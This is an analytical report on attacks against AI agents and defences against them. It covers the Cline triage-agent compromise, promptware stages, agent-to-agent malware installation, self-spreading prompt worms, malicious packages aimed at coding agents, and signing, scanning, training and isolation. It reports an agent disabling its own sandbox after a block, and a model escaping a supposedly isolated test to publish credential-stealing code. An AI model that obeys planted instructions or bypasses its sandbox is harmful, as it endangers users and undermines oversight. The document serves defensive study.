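Uninstalling the extension could leave the backdoor in place, because the malicious code had created separate scripts that the operating system started automatically. Cursor advised affected users to isolate the computer and replace any credentials accessible from it. This attack persisted through the operating system's start-up files and list of SSH keys, whereas SANDWORM_MODE's rogue server persisted in the assistants' settings. A clean-up that checks only one of these places can miss an attacker who used the other.

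## The deployed agent as a stepping stone to other systems

An attacker may manipulate one agent to try to reach a company's release system, its customers or a second agent with more permissions. Agents send messages, change shared code and pass work to other agents, and whoever receives the result usually treats it as coming from the agent's owner.

### The argument

The argument that agents make good stepping stones has four premises. The report job illustrates them if the colleague who receives the summary also has an agent that reads incoming mail and can run programs.

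1. The agent holds authority that its user delegated, so an outsider can try to use it as a confused deputy.
2. Its actions look like normal work. The user asked for an email, so an email doesn't stand out.
3. Other people, systems and agents trust its output. The colleague's agent receives a message from a known sender, not from a stranger.
4. It can adapt. If a file is missing or a call fails, the model looks for another way, so the attacker doesn't have to plan every step.

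If these premises hold, control of the agent gives the attacker more than the first foothold did. Let *F* be the set of actions the attacker can take from the foothold alone, and *A* the set of actions the attacker can get the agent to bring about. The conclusion requires that

*A* \ *F* ≠ ∅

At least one action in *A* must be missing from *F*. Either delegated authority or the trust of a better-equipped agent can be enough to establish this. The other two premises affect how long the attacker goes unnoticed and how much planning the attack needs.

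How much an attacker gains by manipulating an agent depends heavily on the access they already have. An attacker who can only post text starts with almost nothing, so nearly anything the agent does for them is a gain. Malware that already runs with the user's permissions gains much less. The SANDWORM_MODE worm, for example, stole credentials with its own code whether or not a coding assistant obeyed the worm's tool descriptions.

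### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a separate AI agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people file on Cline's GitHub page. According to the company's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent that read it could run shell commands.

The agent's permissions let it read the code and write on issues, but not change the code. However, it ran in a workflow (an automated job on GitHub's machines) that shared a cache of reusable files with Cline's nightly release workflow. The release workflow held the credentials for publishing Cline.

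*Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes how a hostile issue title could lead the agent to run an outsider's code, which could then use the shared cache to enter the release workflow and copy the credentials. Khan tested the first step in a copy of the repository, and the agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, executed the code in every attempt. Because the credentials for nightly releases could also publish ordinary ones, an attacker could have used them to reach all of Cline's users.

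Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without getting a substantive answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked even though the page Cline used to check the replacement showed no active tokens.

The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials for npm and the extension marketplace Open VSX. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced all the credentials.

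At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, eight days after Khan's disclosure, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program itself was identical to the previous release, and the only functional change to the package was an installation script that put OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

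StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to The Hacker News. Microsoft observed a small but noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations. The number of people affected is uncertain because automated systems also download packages.

Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, rated the overall impact as low. OpenClaw is a legitimate project, the script did not start its background service, and Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. But an installation script runs with the user's permissions, so the same release could have delivered malware.

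### What links the triage agent to the release

Khan showed that the triage agent would run a stranger's code. Cline confirmed that its workflows exposed the npm token and that someone used the token on 17 February. Nobody has publicly shown that this person got it through the triage agent.

Circumstantial evidence supports the link. Between 31 January and 3 February, before Khan's disclosure, Cline's nightly release workflow failed several times in an unusual way. The failures matched the traces left by a tool Khan had published for tampering with such caches. Khan concluded that somebody had apparently tampered with Cline's cache. He called the triage agent "the most obvious path" but said it was unclear whether the attacker had started there. He only presumed that the person behind the February release had exploited the same flaw.

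StepSecurity noted that a user account had published version 2.3.0 by hand. Legitimate releases came from an automated pipeline and carried a record of where and how they were built. The manual release is consistent with a stolen token but doesn't show how the attacker got it.

Rizwan's account presents the triage flaw as the cause but does not identify an issue or workflow run through which the token leaked. The Hacker News went further and wrote that the attack Khan described was exactly what happened, although the same article says the attacker and motive were unknown. The triage agent is the most likely route, and none of these accounts suggests another, but it is still an inference that the token leaked that way.

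The case supports the first premise even without that link. Rizwan wrote that giving a model shell access while it reads untrusted input is equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access. Here, *F* was the ability to open an issue, and *A* included running commands inside Cline's build system. A list of the agent's GitHub permissions would not have shown this danger, which came from the shell and the shared cache.

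### The stages of promptware

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposed the term "promptware" for prompts that work like malware by exploiting an application's model and permissions. It divided such attacks into seven stages, which attackers can skip or combine. The paper appeared a month before the Cline release. The table applies its stages to the route Khan described and to the release that followed.

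| Stage | Meaning | Counterpart in the Cline case |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's context | A hostile issue title |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's refusals | Apparently unnecessary, because the request resembled ordinary work |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt gets the model to explore what it can reach | Unnecessary, because an attacker could study the public workflows in advance |
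| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | Altered files stay in the cache, but they contain code instead of prompts |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the agent new instructions | None described |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems | From the triage workflow to the release workflow |
| Actions on objective | The attacker reaches the final goal | Theft of the publishing tokens, then an unauthorised release |

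The Cline route uses the model only at the start, to run the attacker's code, and relies on conventional techniques after that. Brodt and colleagues found the same pattern in several earlier attacks, in which a prompt got code running and ordinary malware then provided persistence and remote control. Their definition of promptware excludes conventional software exploits, so the Cline route only partly qualifies.

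Brodt and colleagues also applied the stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 covered four or more stages, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 onward. None of the 36 covered more than five. Lateral movement appeared in none of the attacks from 2023, three from 2024 and eight from 2025 onward.

These counts are weak evidence of a trend among criminals. The researchers selected prominent cases, and most were demonstrations, so the increase partly reflects what other researchers chose to build. The collection also provides little evidence for the premise about adaptation. Only one of the 36 attacks, a 2024 demonstration, used the prompt itself to explore its surroundings and determine the next step. The others followed routes a person had worked out beforehand.

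### Requests from another agent

An agent without the permissions an attacker needs may be able to ask another agent that has them to act. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* in July 2025, using three small applications. In each, they tried to get an agent to install malware that would give them remote control of a test computer.

In the first application, a user sent the malicious request directly to an agent with terminal access. In the second, the agent could also search a collection of documents, one of which contained the request in tiny white text. An innocent user then asked a question that led the agent to read that document. In the third, the agent that read the document had no terminal access but could send requests to a second agent that did.

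| Source of the malicious request | Models that installed the malware | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 | 94.4% |
| A poisoned document | 15 of 18 | 83.3% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | 100% |

The 18 models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in versions dated between November 2024 and July 2025. All of them are now more than a year old.

The percentages count models, not attempts. The researchers tried six wordings, each up to three times, and classed a model as vulnerable if a single run succeeded. Suppose a model complied only 10% of the time. Its chance of complying at least once in 18 independent runs would be

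1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

A model that nearly always refused would therefore probably still count as vulnerable. The 100% figure means no model refused every time, not that every attack worked.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 never installed the malware when the request came from the document, but all three did when another agent passed it on. Lupinacci and colleagues concluded that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. A simpler possible explanation is that the second agent's only job was to execute the instructions it received, and the command reached it without the surrounding text that might have looked suspicious. No person sent that agent the same bare command in any of the three applications, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models complied because they trusted another agent or because they were following their assigned role.

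Under either explanation, dividing the work between an agent that reads and an agent that executes removed a safeguard that three of the models had provided on their own. An orchestrator faces a similar risk when it acts on a subagent's false report.

The experiment also supports the premise that the agent's work looks normal, at least to the user. With every model that installed the malware from the document or at another agent's request, the user still received a correct answer to the original question. Monitoring software on the computer might have detected the new program, but nothing in the conversation revealed it.

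### Prompts that copy themselves

If an agent's output can manipulate the next agent, a prompt can spread without further help from the attacker. Brodt and colleagues list several demonstrations. In Morris II (March 2024), an AI email assistant stored a poisoned email, later retrieved it and copied its instructions into outgoing mail, where other people's assistants read them. Prompt Infection (October 2024) spread between agents within one system. AgentHopper (December 2025) spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

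*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading prompt on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network. OpenClaw agents can run commands, keep standing orders in an instruction file and take part in group chats with other agents. The researchers infected one agent, which then tried to infect the next by sharing a link, recommending a malicious skill or sending the text directly in a message.

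An attack counted as successful only if the new victim wrote the attacker's text into its own instruction file, carried out the planted task after a restart, and passed the text on during an ordinary conversation. Across five models and 2,250 trials, 63% of attacks succeeded.

| Route | Average success | Range across the five models | Mean number of infections in a chain (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
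| Link to a web page | 51% | 37–73% | 4.1 |
| Malicious skill | 82% | 53–91% | 4.8 |
| Direct message | 55% | 31–96% | 3.0 |

Chains based on direct messages were shorter because each agent reworded the text before passing it on. A firm order from a coordinator gradually became a vague suggestion from a colleague. Links and skills avoided this problem because every agent received the same file.

AgentWorm's direct messages also come closest to a newer test of trust between agents. Success ranged from 31% on Kimi-K2.5 to 96% on Minimax-M2.5, so by early 2026 models differed widely in how readily they obeyed another agent. These rates don't show that models had improved since Lupinacci and colleagues' tests, because those tests counted the share of models that failed, while AgentWorm's figures are shares of trials. AgentWorm's victims also had to complete three steps rather than run one command.

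The infected agents could also adapt to a limited extent. When a victim hesitated, they wrote follow-up messages, making up to three attempts. The extra attempts raised success rates by 8 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues noted that repetition alone accounted for some of this increase, because a model that refuses once may agree the next time. This kind of persistence takes an attacker very little effort and doesn't require a clever agent.

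Agents that refused to carry out the planted task sometimes still spread the attack. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the attacker's text into its instruction file in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but carried out the task in only 48%. The text was still in the instruction file after five restarts in all 90 trials where this was checked.

Zhang and colleagues projected that an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents would approach its peak within seven or eight rounds of contact if all the agents ran a model as compliant as Minimax-M2.5. The projection assumes that each agent meets five others per round and that all are equally exposed. Neither assumption comes from measurements of real OpenClaw users, so the projection is best treated as a warning about how fast such an attack could grow. In the team's tests, turning on OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely.

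Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, showed that a prompt can also cross from one kind of agent software to another. Their attack passed through three unnamed open-source frameworks without changes for each one. It also let an agent with few permissions get a more powerful one to act for it. They describe the sequence that makes this possible as

*W*(*f*, *t*₁) ≺ *R*(*f*, *t*₂) ≺ *A*(*t*₃)

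Here *W* is the moment the agent writes the attacker's text into a file *f*, *R* is a later moment when the harness loads *f* into the model's context, *A* is a risky action, and ≺ means "comes before". The file is harmless on disk but becomes dangerous when an agent that can still take risky actions reads it, so Zha and Wang argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing.

Zha and Wang found 31 files or records of this kind across the three frameworks. The harness loaded 26 of them as part of the user's prompt and the other five as part of the system prompt. Models obeyed planted text more often when it was in the user's prompt. Zha and Wang withheld the detailed rates while the developers worked on fixes, so their results show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

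### Packages that coding agents choose

A coding agent can also let an attacker into a project by choosing a malicious package. Agents search public registries such as npm for code that suits the task and choose packages based on their documentation. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes PromptMink, a campaign named by Pezo's company, ReversingLabs, that appears to have exploited this.

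The attackers published two layers of packages. The bait packages offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects, with documentation that promoted their performance. They contained no malicious code but automatically installed payload packages, which stole files containing passwords and keys. Later payloads also gave the attackers remote access and copied the source code of whole projects.

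Keeping the payload in a separate package protected the bait package's reputation. When npm removed one payload package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and updated a bait package to use it. Over seven months, ReversingLabs found 60 packages in more than 300 versions. It attributed the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, because the targets, servers and methods resembled the group's earlier work.

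Pezo found two projects that had used the bait:

- In January 2026, a bot called Zora posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that it had created a cryptocurrency. It explained that one of the bait packages had a function it needed.
- On 28 February, a change co-authored by Claude Opus added a bait package to openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous trading agent. The malicious code could then expose the cryptocurrency wallets of people who ran it.

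In the trading agent's case, the attackers published a package, a change written with an AI agent added it to a project, and the package reached other people's machines through that project. The attackers did not need access to the developer's computer or the coding agent's settings.

Pezo inferred from the number of packages, the style of the documentation and these two cases that the attackers were targeting coding agents. Pezo also wrote that the packages had fooled coding agents more successfully than they had fooled people, but two cases can't support that comparison without a count of human victims. A co-author credit doesn't show whether the model or the developer chose the package. Zora's own explanation is more direct evidence that an agent chose it.

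The method is plausible regardless of whom the attackers meant to target. An attacker can test documentation on the same model that developers use and revise it until the model recommends the package, which is much harder to do with human developers. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) found that agents built on four families of models followed instructions planted in a project's documentation. It attributed this to how developers design agents, since an agent that distrusted all documentation would be of little use for programming.

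Attackers may be able to exploit an agent without persuading it. Coding models sometimes name a package that does not exist. If an attacker predicts the name and registers it first, the agent's installation command succeeds and fetches the attacker's code. In May 2026, CSO Online (2026) described such packages as a threat "on the horizon", whereas persuasive bait packages had already appeared. Training the model to resist planted instructions would not help, because it makes the original mistake without any manipulation.

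### Is this only credential theft?

A sceptic could say that all this is just an indirect form of credential theft, and that the triage agent was just another badly protected program. Whoever published the Cline release used a stolen token. Attackers also used stolen publishing credentials to release malicious versions of LiteLLM, without manipulating an agent.

The objection is right about what happened after the theft. By 17 February, the attack no longer depended on the triage agent, which Cline had removed eight days earlier. Revoking the correct token would have prevented the release.

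But even if Cline had replaced every credential, another hostile issue could have exposed the new ones as long as the triage agent stayed the same. Khan pointed out that attackers previously had to contribute code, compromise a maintainer or exploit an existing weakness in the automated workflows to get this kind of access. With the agent, they only had to write an issue to get in, and the later steps used old techniques.

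One way to distinguish the two problems is to ask whether an attack would still work after the defenders replaced every password and key. Lupinacci and colleagues' attack through a second agent would still work, because the agent that read the poisoned document had no terminal credential to steal and reached the terminal by sending a request to the second agent. AgentWorm would also keep spreading, because each agent uses its own legitimate permissions to edit its instruction file and send messages.

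The objection is stronger as a claim about frequency. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and found 199 that met their criteria. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 76 were prompt injections. Prompt injection is evidently much more common in demonstrations than in reported harm, though some real attacks may be missing from the reports because an agent's actions can look like normal work.

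The same researchers rebuilt 96 of the incidents as offline tests, each with a control that lacked only the suspected cause, and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them. The models caused harm in 0% to 28% of runs when the cause was an instruction planted in something the agent read, and in 49% to 73% when it was a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval. The rate was at most 1% in the controls for both groups.

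The tests counted any harm, not only access to another system, and just 13 of them involved malicious or altered components. Even so, attacks through compromised tooling succeeded much more often than planted text on all five models. An attacker who can tamper with an agent's tools therefore probably has a better starting point than one who can only plant text for it to read.

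## What signing, scanning, training and isolation can guarantee

None of the main defences against compromised tooling covers every attack. Signing and pinning show where software came from and whether it has changed. Scanning estimates whether text or code is malicious. Training makes a model less likely to obey planted instructions, and isolation limits what an agent can do once an attacker has deceived it.

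The table shows what each defence would prove if it worked perfectly. The last column returns to the report job, in which the agent looks up a colleague's address, summarises a report and emails the summary.

| Defence | What a perfect version would prove | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signing and pinning | Who published a tool, and that nobody has changed it since | The publisher's own description is false |
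| Scanning | The text or code has none of the features the scanner looks for | find_contact returns a well-formed but false address |
| Training | The model never obeys planted instructions | The model believes the false address |
| Isolation | The agent takes no action outside its permissions | The agent misuses a permission the job requires |

### Signed but deceptive

A digital signature shows who approved a file and that it has not changed since. A pin ties the user to one version. The user records a hash, or fingerprint, of the content and accepts only content with the same hash. If *H* is the hash function, *p* the recorded fingerprint and *x* the content that arrives, the check is

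*H*(*x*) = *p*

A false statement passes this check as easily as a true one, provided it was there when the user recorded the pin.

The Agent-to-Agent protocol lets providers sign their agent cards but doesn't require it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues pointed out that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims about an agent's skills, or text meant to influence the orchestrator. The card for Einstein, the cryptocurrency agent, included an instruction to recommend it. If Einstein's owner had signed that card, the signature would have been valid and orchestrators would have read the same instruction.

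Signatures are more useful when an attacker breaks into an honest provider's website and replaces its card. The orchestrator can reject the new card as long as it knows which key to expect and the provider keeps that key somewhere else. Signatures don't protect against an attacker who also controls the signing system, which is why the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 had a genuine signature.

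### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents install plug-ins from marketplaces, which can pin each plug-in to a commit, a snapshot of its code identified by a 40-character hash. Somebody reviews the snapshot once, and the agent is supposed to run only that code. In September 2026, the security company AIR showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not enforce this restriction, a flaw it called Plugin4Shell.

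*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explained that the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked what they had received. Someone who controlled a plug-in's repository could give different code the pinned hash as its name, and Git would deliver that code instead. The agent would then report that it had cleanly installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different fault with the same result. The fix is one line of code that checks which version was actually installed and stops if it doesn't match the pin.

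Users did not have to do anything for the attack to work, because Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins in the background by default. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the swap could reach people who had installed a harmless version as soon as the marketplace moved the pin to a newer version. The attacker could publish a useful plug-in and turn it malicious later, or take over someone else's repository. AIR reported finding 925 skills in use that someone had taken over from their original maintainers. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the vendors' fixes confirm that the flaw was real.

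Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it. GitHub answered that its site blocks names that imitate hashes, but the researchers objected that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. A marketplace can't fix the flaw alone, because the last check has to happen on the user's computer.

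Plugin4Shell was a fault in four programs, not in pinning itself. A correct check would have stopped the swap, though users would still have depended on whoever reviewed the pinned version.

### What a pin leaves out

A pin may also cover less than its user thinks. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that an MCP server pinned to one exact release had run with 15 different sets of dependencies (the other packages a program needs) in five weeks. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) explains that the launcher fetched the pinned release but chose its dependencies again each time it rebuilt the installation, without using the project's own list of exact versions and hashes. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including the one that handles encryption.

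Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them would fetch dependencies from a public registry. It then froze the complete set of packages for five servers. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time.

A frozen server avoids a hijacked release that may be available for only minutes or hours, but it also misses genuine fixes until somebody updates the list. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those outdated packages mattered for security. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night.

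Many plug-ins are not pinned to a specific version. Red Hat (2026) warned that a user who reinstalls such a plug-in gets whatever code is then on the repository's main branch, and that this code runs with all the user's permissions.

Pinning is weakest for tools that run on somebody else's computer. A host can record the hash of find_contact's description and reject the description if it changes, which would stop a rug pull. But the host can't pin code it never receives, so the server could later start returning false addresses without changing the description.

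### Scanning and false alarms

A scanner can miss a malicious item or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Whether its warnings are worth acting on also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are malicious.

Malicious skills seem to be rare. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious. Suppose that a scanner checks 100,000 skills, of which 157 are malicious, and that it detects 97.0% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1.7% of the rest. These are the best rates that SECCARD achieved on altered agent cards. Nobody has measured them on skills, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

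| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 152 | 5 | 157 |
| Harmless | 1,697 | 98,146 | 99,843 |
| Total | 1,849 | 98,151 | 100,000 |

Only 152 of the 1,849 warnings are correct, or about 8%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of warnings that are correct is

*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

For half the warnings to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1.7% to about 0.15%.

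The result depends heavily on the base rate. Trent also cited a study by the security company Snyk, in which 13.4% of skills had at least one critical problem. At that rate, 90% of the same scanner's warnings would be correct. Snyk's figure includes careless mistakes such as exposed passwords, so a scanner's apparent accuracy depends partly on what its maker counts as a problem.

Even the scanner in the first example could be useful, because a marketplace could have people review the 1,849 skills it flagged instead of all 100,000. If the marketplace blocked every flagged skill automatically, it would reject 1,697 harmless ones.

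The example also assumes that attackers don't adapt, but they can often run their text through the same scanner and revise it until it passes. When Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the rules of their policy gate, the attacks got past it every time.

Scanners that look for known vulnerabilities compare installed software with a published list, so they miss flaws that are not on it. In September 2026, the developers of the coding agent OpenCode fixed a flaw that let a malicious MCP server run code on Windows computers, but they did not publish an advisory or obtain a standard identifier for it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026), ordinary scanners will therefore not tell users of the older versions that they need to update.

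### How far training has come

Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. In summer 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The table combines The Space Lab's figures for 15 attempts with a figure for Claude Fable 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

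| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a competitor's publication, though an outside company built the benchmark.

Attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against Opus 5 with 15 attempts as with one. Real attackers can often make many attempts with little effort, because one poisoned web page may reach thousands of agents. If the 0.2% success rate held outside the benchmark, an attack on a page read by 10,000 agents would still succeed about 20 times.

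A separate test with a web browser produced a different ranking. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time on Opus 5 and 0.93% on Sonnet 5. Anthropic then turned on auto mode, which adds one check for hidden instructions in what the model reads and another for dangerous actions before they run. With both checks, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true rate of up to

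1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

would still give this result at least one time in twenty. Real attackers also don't choose at random. They look for whatever the checks miss.

The AI Now Institute had already demonstrated such a case on slightly older models, including Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Its researchers built a software project that led Claude Code and Codex to run harmful code during a security review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. The automatic approval modes classified the command as safe. This was a coding task and Anthropic's 129 scenarios used a browser, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a perfect score in one setting may not carry over to another.

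Digital Applied (2026) cited coding results from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. In a test with 200 attempts per scenario, attackers who adapted their text succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

Developers publish such results unevenly. When VentureBeat compared three developers in March 2026, only one had published how attack success changed between 1 and 200 attempts, and only one had published results with and without safeguards. A single success rate is hard to interpret without this information.

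There is also some evidence from a real attack, although it is a single case reported by a vendor. Pillar Security described a campaign in which an attacker's AI agent broke into popular software projects. In one project that used Claude Code to review changes, the attacker replaced the instruction file with hostile text. Claude Code took no more than 82 seconds to refuse to follow it, and Pillar Security considered this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened.

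Even if models resisted every planted instruction, they could still accept false search results, as Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 often did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

### Can a filter ever be enough?

Many researchers argue that filters and training can never fully solve the problem. The argument runs as follows:

1. Instructions and information reach the model as one sequence of text, and nothing outside the model enforces a boundary between them.
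2. A filter therefore has to judge from the content whether a sentence is a hostile instruction.
3. The same sentence can be legitimate in one place and hostile in another, and an attacker can reword it endlessly.
4. No filter can therefore guarantee that it will catch every attack.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and David C had the same doubt.

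Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* that a model's behaviour is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every question about it. They conclude that an attacker can always find a way to make the model do something forbidden. This doesn't follow, because failing to prove that a model is safe doesn't show that an attack exists. For example, a model that never produced a tool call would be safe in their sense, though useless as an agent.

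The weaker conclusion, that filters can't offer a guarantee, is harder to dispute. Few security measures offer guarantees, and people still rely on spam filters that make mistakes, which is reasonable when the mistakes are minor and reversible. A 0.2% failure rate per attack is acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but probably not for one that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, because one successful attack may empty the wallet.

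Another objection is that the shared context is a design choice. Future models might process instructions and data through separate channels, which would remove the first premise. Role labels are an attempt at this, but Ye and colleagues found that writing style could outweigh them.

The shared context makes planted instructions hard to filter. False results would be hard to filter even with separate channels, because a false address from find_contact, for example, contains no instruction.

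### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Isolation limits the damage an attacker can do after deceiving the agent. The simplest form is least privilege, giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. In the report job, the harness could let read_file open only the report and let send_email write only to people inside the company. A poisoned tool description then could not make the agent open a private key, and a poisoned tool result could not make it send the summary to an outside address.

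These limits work even if the attacker completely misleads the model. But somebody has to set them for each task, and a user who wants one agent for many jobs will tend to grant it every permission that any of those jobs needs.

A stricter design separates planning from untrusted data. One model reads the user's request but not the report, and writes a fixed plan: read the report, summarise it, look up the address and send the email. A second model, which has no tools, reads the report and produces the summary. A planted instruction in the report can spoil the summary but can't add a step to the plan. The planning model still has to read the tools' descriptions, so this design doesn't stop tool poisoning unless somebody has checked those descriptions first.

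The harness can also track where each value came from. Let src(*v*) be the set of sources that contributed to a value *v*, and let *T* be the set of sources the user trusts. A rule for send_email could require

src(recipient) ⊆ *T*

An address from the report would fail, since an outsider may have written the report. If the user trusts find_contact, a false address from it passes, but if the user doesn't, the agent can't email anyone whose address it has to look up.

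This helps explain why strict tracking stopped every data attack in Choi and colleagues' tests but also left most harmless tasks unfinished.

### A rule checker outside the model

Wu and colleagues built a system that checks each action against fixed rules before the agent can take it. They treat the model as the attacker, so security doesn't depend on how well the model resists deception. The agent has to express every action in a formal language, and a program called a solver uses logic to determine whether the action would break a rule.

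Let *s* be the current state of the system, *a* the proposed action, δ(*s*, *a*) the state that would result, and Φ the set of safety rules. The system permits *a* only if

δ(*s*, *a*) ⊨ Φ

where ⊨ means "satisfies". If the system starts in a safe state and every action passes this check, every later state is safe too.

The check can also catch a forbidden action that an attacker has split into harmless-looking parts, if the state records what has already happened. For example, if a rule limits total transfers to $1,000, a filter that checks each transfer separately would allow three transfers of $400. With a running total, the solver allows the first two and blocks the third, which would bring the total to $1,200.

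In the researchers' tests on money transfers, no attack succeeded and the system blocked no legitimate action. The logical check averaged 0.44 milliseconds. In a second test, an agent spent 12 rounds trying to steal data from a simulated company and failed. Both scenarios had clear rules, so they are weak evidence that the system would also avoid false alarms in ordinary office work, where rules are much harder to write down.

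The proof also assumes that every action passes through the checker before reaching the outside world, that the attacker cannot alter the solver or the rules, and that the formal version of an action matches what happens. The last assumption fails when a tool does something other than what its call specifies, as a tool on a malicious server can.

The system also does not stop attacks that break no rule. If a compromised lookup tool returns a false account number, a transfer of 400 dollars to that account would still be within a limit on the total. A rule that lists approved accounts would block the transfer. But no comparable rule can detect that a summary omits a budget overrun, because a summary can be false even when no forbidden action has been taken.

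### When isolation fails

Isolation works only if the agent can't remove it. Forever Security tested Cursor with a web page that hid a command behind a harmless-looking button. After the user approved the command with one keypress, Cursor's sandbox blocked it. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, as Help Net Security reported, although nothing on the page told it to. Agents respond to most failed commands by changing something and trying again. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October.

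Isolation can also fail because the person setting it up makes a mistake. Trent described a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. The model apparently believed it was still in a simulation and published a package containing code to steal credentials. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, which lost its credentials. No outside attacker was involved, but a deceived agent with the same access could have done the same damage.

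### What approval shows

Perfect human approval would prove that a person agreed to the action the dialog described. It protects the user only if the description is accurate and the person can judge it.

In July 2026, Wiz reported that six coding assistants failed at least one of these conditions. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) described how a project could contain a file that was a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. The dialogs that appeared before the change named the harmless file, but the change affected the sensitive one. Claude Code's model had identified the real target in its reasoning, but the dialog did not show it. Windsurf changed the file before its buttons appeared, and Augment showed no dialog at all.

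Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products, while Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the problem but not fixed it when Wiz published its findings. Anthropic disputed that this was a vulnerability, because the developer had trusted the folder and approved the edit, but current versions of Claude Code warn about such links. Wiz found no sign that attackers had used the flaw.

Anthropic's argument would be stronger if the developer had seen which file would change. But even an accurate dialog can't help a user who shares the agent's false belief, for instance about the colleague's address.

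### Correct outputs and complete logs

Users often judge an agent by its result, so they can miss forbidden actions it took along the way. In *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to choose among three similarly named programs for tasks such as removing personal details from a document. All three programs produced the same correct output, but one also did something the task forbade, such as sending data out or reading an unrelated file. The agents could inspect the code before running it, and none of the programs contained hidden instructions.

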